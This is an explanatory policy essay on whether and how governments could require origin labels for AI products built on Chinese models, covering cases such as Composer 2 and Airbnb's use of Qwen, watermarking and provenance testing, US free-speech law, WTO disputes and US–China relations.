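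Contracts are even weaker evidence of control. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal shows that Anthropic was not under state control, although the designation shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a company it does not own.

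Governments can also try to shape answers through purchasing. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covers what agencies buy, while China's rules cover services offered to the public. But a developer that sells the same model to everyone could end up changing it for all its customers.

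Under Dragomir and Söderström's approach, each of these cases would get separate entries for ownership, funding and control over content. China would differ from the others mainly in control over content, which is the entry that matters for a model's answers. A single "state-affiliated" label would hide this difference.

### Companies that move

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Its founders said early that year that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that they had fine-tuned. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, and China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export rules.

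A label based on headquarters would have identified Manus as Singaporean, although its founders and early engineering were Chinese and one of its main models was American. Beijing's review suggests that a government can remain interested in a company after its office moves abroad, and keep leverage over staff and technology still in the country. Developers could change a label based on registered address by moving, while one based on the founders' nationality would follow them wherever they worked. A labeller could reduce both problems by looking at where the engineers work and which government can still block the company's decisions, but would need to investigate to establish those facts.

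### What Airbnb and DoorDash run

The House report contains the best-documented examples of Chinese models inside American products. Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will be sent to China.

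Airbnb replied publicly that the vast majority of its AI activity uses American models. Both accounts can be accurate. A company can measure its AI use by tasks, text processed or money spent, and cheap Chinese models will make up the smallest share when the measure is money. A rule that exempted "minor" use would have to specify the measure.

The two Airbnb models would also need different labels. Guests talk to the assistant, so they could see a notice on the chat screen. The summaries are presumably for Airbnb's own staff, so a guest whose complaint went through Qwen would never see an output that could carry a label.

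DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that met its own $5,000 minimum. A family is a group of related models under one name, so the number of individual models could be larger. The 25 families come to at least $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. But a website notice reading "we use Chinese models" would be equally true of DoorDash and of a firm that ran everything on DeepSeek.

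DoorDash could answer the committees because it had records. The committees had asked Airbnb for the name, version and developer of each Chinese model it used or tested, the business function the model served and how the company ran it. For models it reached through an outside service, Airbnb also had to give the country of incorporation of every company that handled the data and the location of every server. The committees got the facts an origin label would need, but it took document requests to three companies over several months.

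### How a developer identified Composer 2

Anysphere launched Composer 2 as its own model on 19 March 2026, without mentioning the Chinese model it was built on. Within hours, a developer called Fynn identified that model by sending requests from Anysphere's Cursor app through a proxy, a program that sits between an app and the internet and records the traffic. According to VentureBeat, one request contained the model's internal ID, which referred to Kimi.

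Fynn needed luck as well as skill, because the request would have revealed nothing if Anysphere had given the model a neutral internal name. Customers who asked the company had not always got a direct answer either. In *Composer 1 LLM security*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer asked whether Composer 1, an earlier model, derived from a Chinese one. The reply began by saying that Cursor's models ran in the United States, Canada and Iceland. Hosting matters for privacy, but the customer had asked about the model's origin because he feared that it might write insecure code.

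After users pressed Anysphere, the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving this out of the announcement "a miss".

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name to users, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Cursor Composer 2 & Kimi K2.5*. The same article puts Cursor's revenue above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Moonshot later said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, so the requirement may not have applied. Still, the licence shows that a Chinese developer may welcome a label that American officials regard as a mark of shame.

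### Classifying Composer 2

The country assigned to Composer 2, for example, depends on the test used. Each row of this table uses a different fact to assign the model a country.

| Test | Fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's headquarters | Anysphere, in San Francisco | American |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | Chinese |
| Largest share of training | About three-quarters of the computing came from Cursor | American |
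| Place of hosting | Fireworks' servers in the United States, Canada and possibly elsewhere | No single country, but not China |
| Owner in March 2026 | Anysphere's founders, staff and investors | Mostly American |
| Owner since August 2026 | SpaceX | American |

Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the purchase. By December, SpaceX had also renamed the tool Grok Build (Ehsan, 2026). A label issued in March that named the tool and its owner would have been out of date on both points within nine months, though the base model's origin had not changed.

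If government money counted as state affiliation, the change of owner would also have made Composer 2 "US state-affiliated" without changing its weights, because SpaceX earns large sums from NASA and the US military.

The hosting row is the most reassuring for customers who worry about privacy. Cursor lists Fireworks as the host of its custom models. According to ConductAtlas' *China Infrastructure and Subprocessor Exclusion*, Cursor also states that it has no infrastructure in China and does not use Chinese companies to process data. It is still unclear how much of the model's behaviour comes from Moonshot.

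Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from its base, Moonshot's Kimi, and the rest from Cursor. Robinson had an obvious interest in a low figure for Kimi. Computing is also a poor measure of influence, because a model may get its basic abilities from the base even if most of the computing comes later.

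The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team chose Kimi K2.5 after testing its knowledge of code, among other things. The team first trained the model further on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good solutions to realistic programming tasks. The table compares the percentage scores of Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in Cursor's own testing.

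| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's gains over Kimi are large on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, and smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs. Moonshot's own score for Kimi on the public test is 73.0, which would make the gain there less than a point. Cursor clearly changed how the model programs, but its report describes no training on political subjects, so whatever Kimi had learned about Taiwan or Tiananmen probably survived. Much of Composer 2's coding skill can therefore fairly be called American, though its politics are probably Chinese.

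Even the label "Chinese" may be incomplete. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) records that in July the director of the White House science office said Moonshot may have run a covert platform to copy American models' abilities on a large scale. If he is right, some of the behaviour that Kimi brought from Beijing to San Francisco originally came from American models.

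A sentence can describe a model's developer, base model and hosting location better than a tag can: "Built by an American company from a Chinese base model, and hosted outside China." This is short enough for a chat screen, and each part could be checked separately.

### Labels attached to the output

Checking it is the remaining difficulty. One approach is to look for a mark on what the model produced.

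For pictures, video and documents, that mark can be provenance metadata. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the software that makes a file also records which tool made it and when. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and adds a digital signature to the record and the hash that only the signer can produce. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has edited the file, the hash no longer matches.

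The signature protects the record against forgery but not removal. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and many platforms discard metadata from uploaded files. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with this kind of metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was artificial.

Provenance metadata is less likely to stay with text than with other media. When someone copies an assistant's reply into an email, the computer copies the characters and perhaps their formatting, but the record of who wrote them stays in the original app or document because plain text has nowhere to store it. Even when metadata survives, it names whatever the signer chose to enter, and existing rules require the name of the service provider, not the base model.

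A watermark puts the mark in the words themselves. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the green one. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the count with chance:

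z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a watermarked model picks green tokens 70 percent of the time. A 200-token reply would contain about 140 green tokens, which gives z = 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7, a score that ordinary text would almost never reach. A 40-token reply, such as a message about a late checkout, would contain about 28, which gives z = 8 ÷ 3.16, or about 2.5.

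A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer unmarked texts but misses more marked ones. At z = 4, chance alone would flag about one unmarked text in 30,000, or two or three a day among 80,000 messages, but the test would miss most of the 40-token replies. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch about half of those replies but wrongly flag about 500 of the 80,000 unmarked messages a day. Rewording the text with another AI model also weakens the signal, because the other model chooses the new words.

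A more basic obstacle for origin labels is that the software running the model adds the watermark, so the company running that software decides whether to use one. Alibaba, for example, cannot make Airbnb watermark the replies from its copy of Qwen. Researchers have trained watermarks into model weights, but fine-tuning tends to erode them, and most deployers start by fine-tuning. Watermarks can help a company recognise text from its own service, but they are a poor way to identify a base model that somebody wants to hide.

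### Comparing a model with its suspected parent

An investigator with access to the weights has a better chance of tracing a model's origin. Developers who train from scratch start with random numbers, so corresponding weights in two unrelated models should not closely match. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its base model. Comparing the two models' weights can reveal the relationship even if someone has changed the derivative's name and documentation.

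Heavier changes make the comparison harder to interpret. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had a different size and design. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's work. Huawei denied it. The correlation's value as evidence depends on how strongly unrelated models correlate on the same measure, and HonestAGI and Huawei disagreed about that too.

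When a company keeps a model's weights private, as Anysphere does with Composer 2, outsiders can only compare its behaviour with that of other models. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena developed a test for this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They give the suspected derivative and the suspected base the same prompts and count how often the two choose the same next token. If the suspected derivative agrees with the base significantly more often than unrelated models do, they conclude that it derives from the base.

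On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the weights. But the largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, about 260 times as many, and Composer 2 had far more additional training than a typical hobbyist's fine-tune.

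The share of correct accusations would also change outside the laboratory, because it depends on how many of the tested products are derivatives. Suppose that a test finds 85 percent of Qwen derivatives and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. An agency tests 1,000 products:

| Products really built on Qwen | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
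| 100 | 85 | 18 | 83% |
| 10 | 8 or 9 | about 20 | 30% |

The 2 percent figure is an assumption, but the pattern holds for any test that makes mistakes. Screening every AI product on the market would produce many false accusations if hidden derivatives were rare. Testing only products that were already under suspicion, for example because of a stray model ID in their traffic, would produce far fewer.

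Identifying the model behind a commercial product is harder than identifying one in a controlled study. An assistant may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, add hidden instructions to every request, or block the unusual prompts that a tester would use. Distillation, which means training a model on another's answers, can also make a model imitate the other without containing any of its weights. In December 2024, for example, users found that a new DeepSeek model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Asking a model who made it is therefore close to useless, and even a careful behavioural test might mistake the model that supplied the training answers for the one that supplied the weights.

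For these reasons, identification would have to rely mainly on the deployer's records, with an AI bill of materials passing the base model's name along the chain of suppliers. Forensic tests could serve as spot checks, much as tax authorities rely on returns and audit a few of them. Composer 2's base model would have been easy to identify under such a system, because Anysphere's researchers had recorded which model they chose and why.

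An accused company would also need a way to respond to the claim. A developer that trained its own model could produce training logs and early versions of the weights, which are hard to fake. A travel company that bought its assistant from a contractor would have neither, and would have to ask the contractor for them.

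## Could a government lawfully require such labels?

The US government could probably make companies disclose that a product is "built on a model developed in China". It would have more trouble requiring the words "developer subject to Chinese government control", and courts would very likely strike down a compulsory notice that a product "may contain state propaganda". The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as to silence them.

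No court has ruled on an origin label for AI. The best guides are cases about a lawyer's advertisement, meat, minerals, pregnancy centres and Canadian films.

### The lenient test for plain facts

When a law makes someone deliver a particular message, American courts normally apply *strict scrutiny*. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules about *commercial speech*, roughly advertising and other speech about a sale. They are more lenient still with some compulsory disclosures, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985).

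Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers for clients injured by a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him, partly for this omission, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand.

The justices reasoned that Ohio had only required Zauderer to say a little more, not stopped him from saying anything, and that his interest in keeping facts out of his advertising was "minimal". A state could therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and was not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio didn't have to produce a survey showing that readers confuse fees with costs, or prove that no less restrictive measure would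 work.

The closest AI equivalent is a company that advertises a renamed model as its own, as Anysphere did with Composer 2. A rule requiring sellers of "proprietary" models to name the base model would resemble Ohio's. Airbnb doesn't claim to have built Qwen, so requiring it to name the model would need a justification other than preventing deception.

### Origin labels on meat

In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), meat companies challenged a 2013 rule that required labels such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". The case was decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules. The companies argued that the lenient test for required disclosures applied only to rules against deception, and that the government was merely satisfying shoppers' "idle curiosity".

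The full court disagreed on both points. It held that the test can cover other government interests, and found a substantial one here for a combination of reasons. Congress had required origin labels on various products since 1890, consumers had shown interest in where their food came from, and labels could limit the economic damage from a food poisoning outbreak by showing which country's products to avoid. The companies did not dispute the facts on the labels. They objected to the word "slaughtered", but the rule allowed "harvested" instead.

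Much of this reasoning applies to AI. If researchers found a flaw in one developer's models, a label could help customers avoid those models without abandoning every assistant, although a country's name is a much less precise guide than a model's name. The historical argument is weaker for AI because Congress has never required origin labels on software.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result for a different reason. He wrote that the question of whether the government may require "Made in China" on a Chinese import "probably answers itself". But he thought consumer curiosity alone could never justify a disclosure, since some customers might also want to know a business owner's political affiliation. He relied instead on the government's long-standing interest in helping American producers against foreign competitors.

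Kavanaugh noticed that government lawyers had avoided mentioning this interest, apparently because of the international repercussions. Officials defending a notice about Chinese models would have the same problem. If they said openly that they wanted companies to switch to American models, they would have a stronger case before a judge like Kavanaugh but a weaker one in a trade dispute.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, thought the majority had made the test circular. Any disclosure rule informs consumers, so if informing them is a sufficient government interest, the government will nearly always win.

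### What the lenient test does not cover

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) set firmer limits. California had required two notices from pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Court found, 5–4, that both notices probably violated the First Amendment.

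The licensed clinics' notice failed the lenient test because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The unlicensed centres' notice was a true statement about the centres, but California had no evidence that women mistook them for licensed clinics. The notice also had to appear in every advertisement, so a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry 29 more words, in as many as 13 languages.

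One line on the travel company's chat screen would be a light burden, but a paragraph under every reply about baggage would start to resemble California's billboard. The government would also need evidence that the notice addresses a real problem.

The Court also objected that California's rule covered some centres but not similar ones nearby, which raises the suspicion that a government is targeting speakers it dislikes. A notice required only for Chinese models would be open to the same objection. Meat labels named every country involved, including the United States, and Kavanaugh counted that even-handedness in their favour.

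The justices added that they were not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer predicted that this vague reassurance would lead to more lawsuits. Courts still disagree about whether "uncontroversial" means that nobody disputes the fact or that nobody argues about the subject. "Developed in China" could easily qualify as factual, but a company might argue that Chinese AI has become too divisive a subject to count as uncontroversial. The Court mentioned the exception for factual commercial disclosures again in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about state control of therapists' speech, but did not settle the question.

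### Notices on company websites

The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November would put notices on companies' websites. The D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier requirement of that kind in April 2014. After Congress passed a law about minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo, manufacturers had to report to regulators and on their websites any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". According to Justia's *Nat'l Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al. v. SEC, et al* (2014), the judges called the label a metaphor that conveyed moral responsibility for the Congo war and said that it made a company "confess blood on its hands".

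After the meat ruling widened the lenient test, the same court reconsidered the minerals rule and reaffirmed its decision by two votes to one in August 2015, as the law firm Steptoe recounts. The majority held that the lenient test applies to advertising and point-of-sale labels, and that these reports were neither.

That is awkward for the American plan, because a web page listing a company's AI suppliers isn't an advertisement, and few customers see it when they buy. A notice on the chat screen would be closer to a product label, so it might be easier to defend, even though it is more intrusive. The government's case would also be stronger if the wording implied no blame. "We use a model developed in China" is much more neutral than "not conflict free", but a judge who had read about a "name and shame" campaign might doubt that the government meant it to be neutral.

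A pending case about AI may matter more than any of these. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the information helps people choose between competing models. A government could use the same argument to defend an origin notice.

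LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that the judge examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules. He also warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed there on 22 July, argues that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

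### Official labels for foreign propaganda

The US government has required labels on foreign political material since the Second World War. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who distribute such material in the United States on behalf of a foreign government or other foreign principal must register and attach a notice identifying themselves and their principal. Until 1995, the Act's term for this material was "political propaganda".

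The U.S. Supreme Court's *Meese v. Keene* (1987) concerned three films from Canada's National Film Board, one on nuclear war and two on acid rain. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show them but feared that doing so would hurt his reputation. He submitted a Gallup poll in which 49.1 percent of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown films that the Justice Department classified as political propaganda.

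The Court accepted that Keene had enough at stake to sue, but ruled against him five to three. Congress had defined "political propaganda" broadly enough to include accurate material that deserved respect, and officials applied the term to allies as well as adversaries. The Act didn't stop anyone from showing the films, and Keene could tell his audience whatever he liked about them. The Court contrasted this with a law it had struck down in 1965, under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

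This ruling is weaker support for a propaganda label on AI than it first appears. The notice on the films named the distributor and the foreign principal and stated that registration did not mean the government approved of the contents, but it did not contain the word "propaganda". The Court did not decide whether the notice was constitutional, because that question was not before it. The Act covers people acting for a foreign principal, and a travel company that downloads Qwen for its own purposes isn't acting for Alibaba.

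A second federal rule requires television and radio stations that lease airtime to announce when a foreign government has sponsored, paid for or supplied a programme, and to record this in their public files. Flick notes in *FCC Foreign Sponsorship Rule in Effect on June 7* that the rule defines foreign governmental entities broadly, to include foreign political parties, agents of foreign principals and some foreign media outlets based in the United States.

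The Federal Communications Commission tightened the rule in 2024 but postponed compliance twice. Since 7 June 2026, a station signing or renewing a lease has had to obtain either a certification from the customer or screenshots as evidence that no foreign government is involved. The commission has again suspended these steps, for up to two years, for certain advertisements and paid public service announcements (FCC, 2026).

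The FCC originally wanted stations to check federal lists of foreign agents themselves. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC lacked the authority, because the statute only requires stations to question their own staff and the people they deal with directly. An AI rule could adopt the certification method, with the travel company asking its contractor to certify the base model's origin. If Congress wanted companies to investigate further, it would have to say so clearly.

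The FCC's rule is also easier to defend in court than an AI rule would be, because courts have long accepted more regulation of broadcasters on the grounds that they use scarce public airwaves, which websites don't. Its trigger is also narrower, so a copy of the rule for AI would cover Abu Dhabi's Falcon but might not cover Qwen.

### The three wordings

| Notice | Strongest argument for it | Main weakness | Likely result in a US court |
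|---|---|---|---|
| "Built on a model developed in China" | A checkable fact about the product, like a meat label | Singles out one country; incomplete for a heavily retrained model | Probably survives on a product or chat screen |
| "Developer subject to Chinese government control" | Chinese law gives the government great power over companies | The developer and deployer may dispute it | Probably fails, unless narrowed to specific facts |
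| "May contain state propaganda" | Tests have found party narratives in some models' answers | A pejorative judgement, and irrelevant to most products | Almost certainly fails |

A company can usually confirm from its own records whether the notice "Built on a model developed in China" is accurate. The notice would be legally safest if the rule applied to every country and let the company add an explanation. Anysphere, for instance, could write that most of the computing behind Composer 2 was its own. The Supreme Court found no burden on Keene's speech partly because he could say more.

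Even this wording could fail if it had to appear on the outputs themselves. A travel company's chat screen is part of selling travel, but a newspaper article, novel or campaign leaflet isn't commercial speech, even if the writer used Qwen to draft it. A law requiring an origin label on such texts would probably face strict scrutiny.

**Developer subject to Chinese government control.** The meat companies agreed that the labels correctly stated where their cattle came from, but a Chinese developer with private shareholders would deny that the government controls it. State control is hard to prove, even for investigators. The deployer would have to make a statement about another company that it couldn't check and might not believe.

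The government could require a label to state a narrower fact, such as "Chinese city governments' investment funds own shares in the developer", which is either true or false. It could also write the notice as "The US government considers this developer state-controlled". That notice would be accurate, but the travel company would still have to deliver the government's accusation to its own customers. The D.C. Circuit noted in the meat case that the lenient test doesn't let a government make companies carry messages biased against them.

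The word "may" makes the label "May contain state propaganda" nearly impossible to disprove, and most readers would take "propaganda" as a condemnation of the content, as Keene's poll suggested. Defenders could compare the label to "may contain nuts", and the Supreme Court has said that it does not question long-accepted health and safety warnings. But a nut warning is based on a known danger in the product, and the party narratives that NIST found in some of DeepSeek's answers are weak evidence that a hotel assistant built on Qwen would produce propaganda.

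Courts have rejected better-supported warnings than that. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit struck down California's requirement for a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not consider it a cancer risk.

The government can say any of these things itself. The Supreme Court suggested that California run its own information campaign instead of using the pregnancy centres to deliver its message. Similarly, an agency that issued a warning about Chinese models would not compel anyone to speak.

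### The WTO dispute over meat labels

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit how its members may treat one another's exports, rejected the labels that the D.C. Circuit had upheld. Canada and Mexico had complained about an earlier version of the American meat rule, from 2009. Processors had to track each animal's origin, and the cheapest way to avoid this work was to buy only American animals. Yet the labels gave shoppers little information, since "Product of the United States and Canada" could apply to animals with several different histories.

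In June 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled against the United States. It accepted that informing consumers about origin could be a legitimate aim but, as the D.C. Circuit read the ruling, objected mainly that the labels were too imprecise. The United States responded with the more detailed 2013 rule but lost again in 2015, and the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate with about $1 billion a year in trade measures. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork that December.

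An AI rule could repeat the 2009 mistake by requiring companies to trace every model in their products while showing customers only "uses Chinese AI". Compliance would be expensive, and customers would learn little. Many companies would respond by dropping Chinese models, as American officials hope, and China could cite this as evidence of discrimination.

### Hong Kong goods marked "Made in China"

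The other dispute was about which name a label should carry. In 2020 the United States decided that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough from Beijing for separate treatment, and ordered that Hong Kong's goods be marked "China". Hong Kong, which is a WTO member in its own right, complained to the WTO.

In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled against the US ban on "Made in Hong Kong" labels. It found that the ban treated Hong Kong's products less favourably, because other members' goods carry the name of the member they come from, as Inquirer Business' *US ban on 'Made in Hong Kong' label breaches trade rules* reports. The United States relied on an exception for essential security interests, but the panel found that it had not shown the emergency in international relations that the exception required. Such rulings are fairly new, as countries avoided taking security exceptions to multilateral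 dispute settlement for almost seventy years, according to *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a scholarly note on the case.

The United States kept the marking requirement. Its trade spokesman said it would not "cede our judgment" on security to the WTO, according to Semafor's *The US can’t say Hong Kong products are 'made in China'*. The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the US had blocked new appointments (Fortune, 2022). The US trade office (USTR) still lists the dispute as "Pending" on its page *Origin Marking Requirement*.

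A similar argument could arise when an AI company moves to another country. If the United States labelled Manus "Chinese" after it had moved its headquarters to Singapore, Singapore could object that its companies were not being labelled as Singaporean.

### Whether a downloaded model counts as a good

Both disputes were about physical goods. The WTO agreements on goods would apply to a Chinese robot or phone with a model inside it, but members have never agreed on whether something that is delivered entirely over the internet is a good, a service or neither.

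In the United States, the Tariff Act of 1930 requires origin marks on imported "articles". In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the same word, in another part of the Act, means physical things and excludes digital data sent from abroad. Officials would therefore probably need a new law or another legal basis to require an origin notice for downloaded models.

If the travel company paid to use Alibaba's online service, the WTO's agreement on services would naturally apply. It generally forbids members to treat one country's services worse than another's, with exceptions for security and some other matters. A notice required only for Chinese services would be hard to reconcile with that rule, while one that gave the country of origin of every service would be much easier to defend. If the company instead downloads Qwen for free and runs it in Ohio, it isn't clear that any trade in services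 has taken place.

### Different answers in Europe

European courts ask whether a labelling rule pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate, not whether the compulsory statement is uncontroversial, which leaves more room for politically sensitive labels. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that food from Israeli settlements in occupied territory must be labelled as coming from a settlement, partly because consumers might care about international law when they shop. An American court might well have found the same wording too controversial for the lenient test.

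EU law is stricter about labels that distinguish between member states. In 1985 the Court of Justice ruled against a British requirement that clothing, shoes and other goods in shops carry origin marks, because the marks let consumers act on prejudice against foreign products. A French law that made companies disclose when a model is German or Italian would probably meet a similar objection. That objection would not apply to an EU-wide rule that covered only models from outside the EU.

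The EU has also gone well beyond labels by banning RT from broadcasting in 2022. Its General Court upheld the ban that July, partly because of the war in Ukraine and because the ban was temporary. A European government defending the label "may contain state propaganda" would still have to show that the warning was accurate and proportionate for the particular product. For a hotel's AI assistant, that would be nearly as hard in France as in the United States.

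## What could origin labels do to relations between states?

Origin labels would probably strain relations between the United States and China less than bans do. No government has yet required such labels on AI, so forecasts of their diplomatic effects are partly conjecture. The best evidence is how governments have reacted to bans on AI products, public accusations against AI companies, and compulsory labels on news organisations.

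### The case that labels lower tension

Officials favoured the American disclosure plan partly because it seemed less likely than restrictions to anger Beijing. A website notice would not block any sales, and Airbnb could keep using Alibaba's Qwen. Officials could also withdraw the rule quickly as a concession in trade talks. If Airbnb did drop Qwen, Alibaba would lose little money at first, since Airbnb says it has never paid a Chinese developer.

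Disclosure might also satisfy legislators who would otherwise push for harsher measures, though the evidence for this is weak so far. Moolenaar welcomed the plan, and two days later his committee asked for bans as well.

The case for labels over a ban is weakened by the fact that both have the same purpose. If every American company gave up Qwen out of embarrassment, Alibaba would be in roughly the same position as under a ban. Labels can avoid a dispute with Beijing only if Beijing cares about the method as well as the result, or if the labels don't work very well.

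China's public statements during 2026 suggest that the method matters somewhat.

| Month | American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Officials reportedly considered investigating and sanctioning Chinese AI companies | The commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests |
| September | Three agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models | A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had not read the reports, and asked Washington to avoid unfounded accusations |
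| October | The Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek out of civilian agencies | The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and again promised "all necessary measures" |
| November | Reuters reported the disclosure plan | The embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances" |

These responses come from China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026), Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) and ChinaTechNews.com's copy of the Reuters report. The first three are Chinese state outlets, so they are better sources for Beijing's official position than for its private intentions. Beijing did not announce a countermeasure in any of the four statements. It objected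 more sharply to the threat of sanctions and to the ban than to the September accusation, although that accusation named six companies and the ban named one.

The timing may explain part of the pattern. Trump and Xi agreed later in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so both governments had a reason to stay calm that month.

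Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day after the disclosure story. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They were further apart on general rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

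The meeting is weak evidence that Beijing would tolerate a disclosure rule, because the plan was only under discussion. Beijing's response to October's order is better evidence. DeepSeek lost customers because of the order, yet the commerce ministry, in the same statement that condemned it, urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. Since Beijing kept talking after a ban, it would probably also keep talking after a rule requiring a website notice. Still, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could test the détente, and a disclosure rule would add another source of friction.

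### Retaliation in kind

Governments have responded to compulsory labels by imposing matching ones before. In November 2017, the US Justice Department made the company that ran RT's American channel register as a foreign agent. Less than two weeks later, Russia enacted a law letting its justice ministry apply the same label to foreign media. In December, the ministry applied it to Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the American government funds.

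In February 2020, the US State Department began treating five Chinese state media organisations as foreign missions, which meant that they had to report their staff and property. The following month it capped the number of Chinese citizens they could employ in the United States. Beijing responded by demanding information about the staff, finances and property of five American news organisations and expelling more than a dozen American journalists. The reporting requirements did little harm to either side. Most of the damage came from the staff cap and the expulsions, which followed within weeks of the first requirement.

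If China required a matching label on American AI, few products would carry it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. However, some Chinese products contain American open-weight models, and Chinese programmers have used American coding tools. According to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), Alibaba barred its employees from using Anthropic's Claude Code starting 10 July 2026. That was one company's decision about its own staff, so it isn't evidence of state retaliation.

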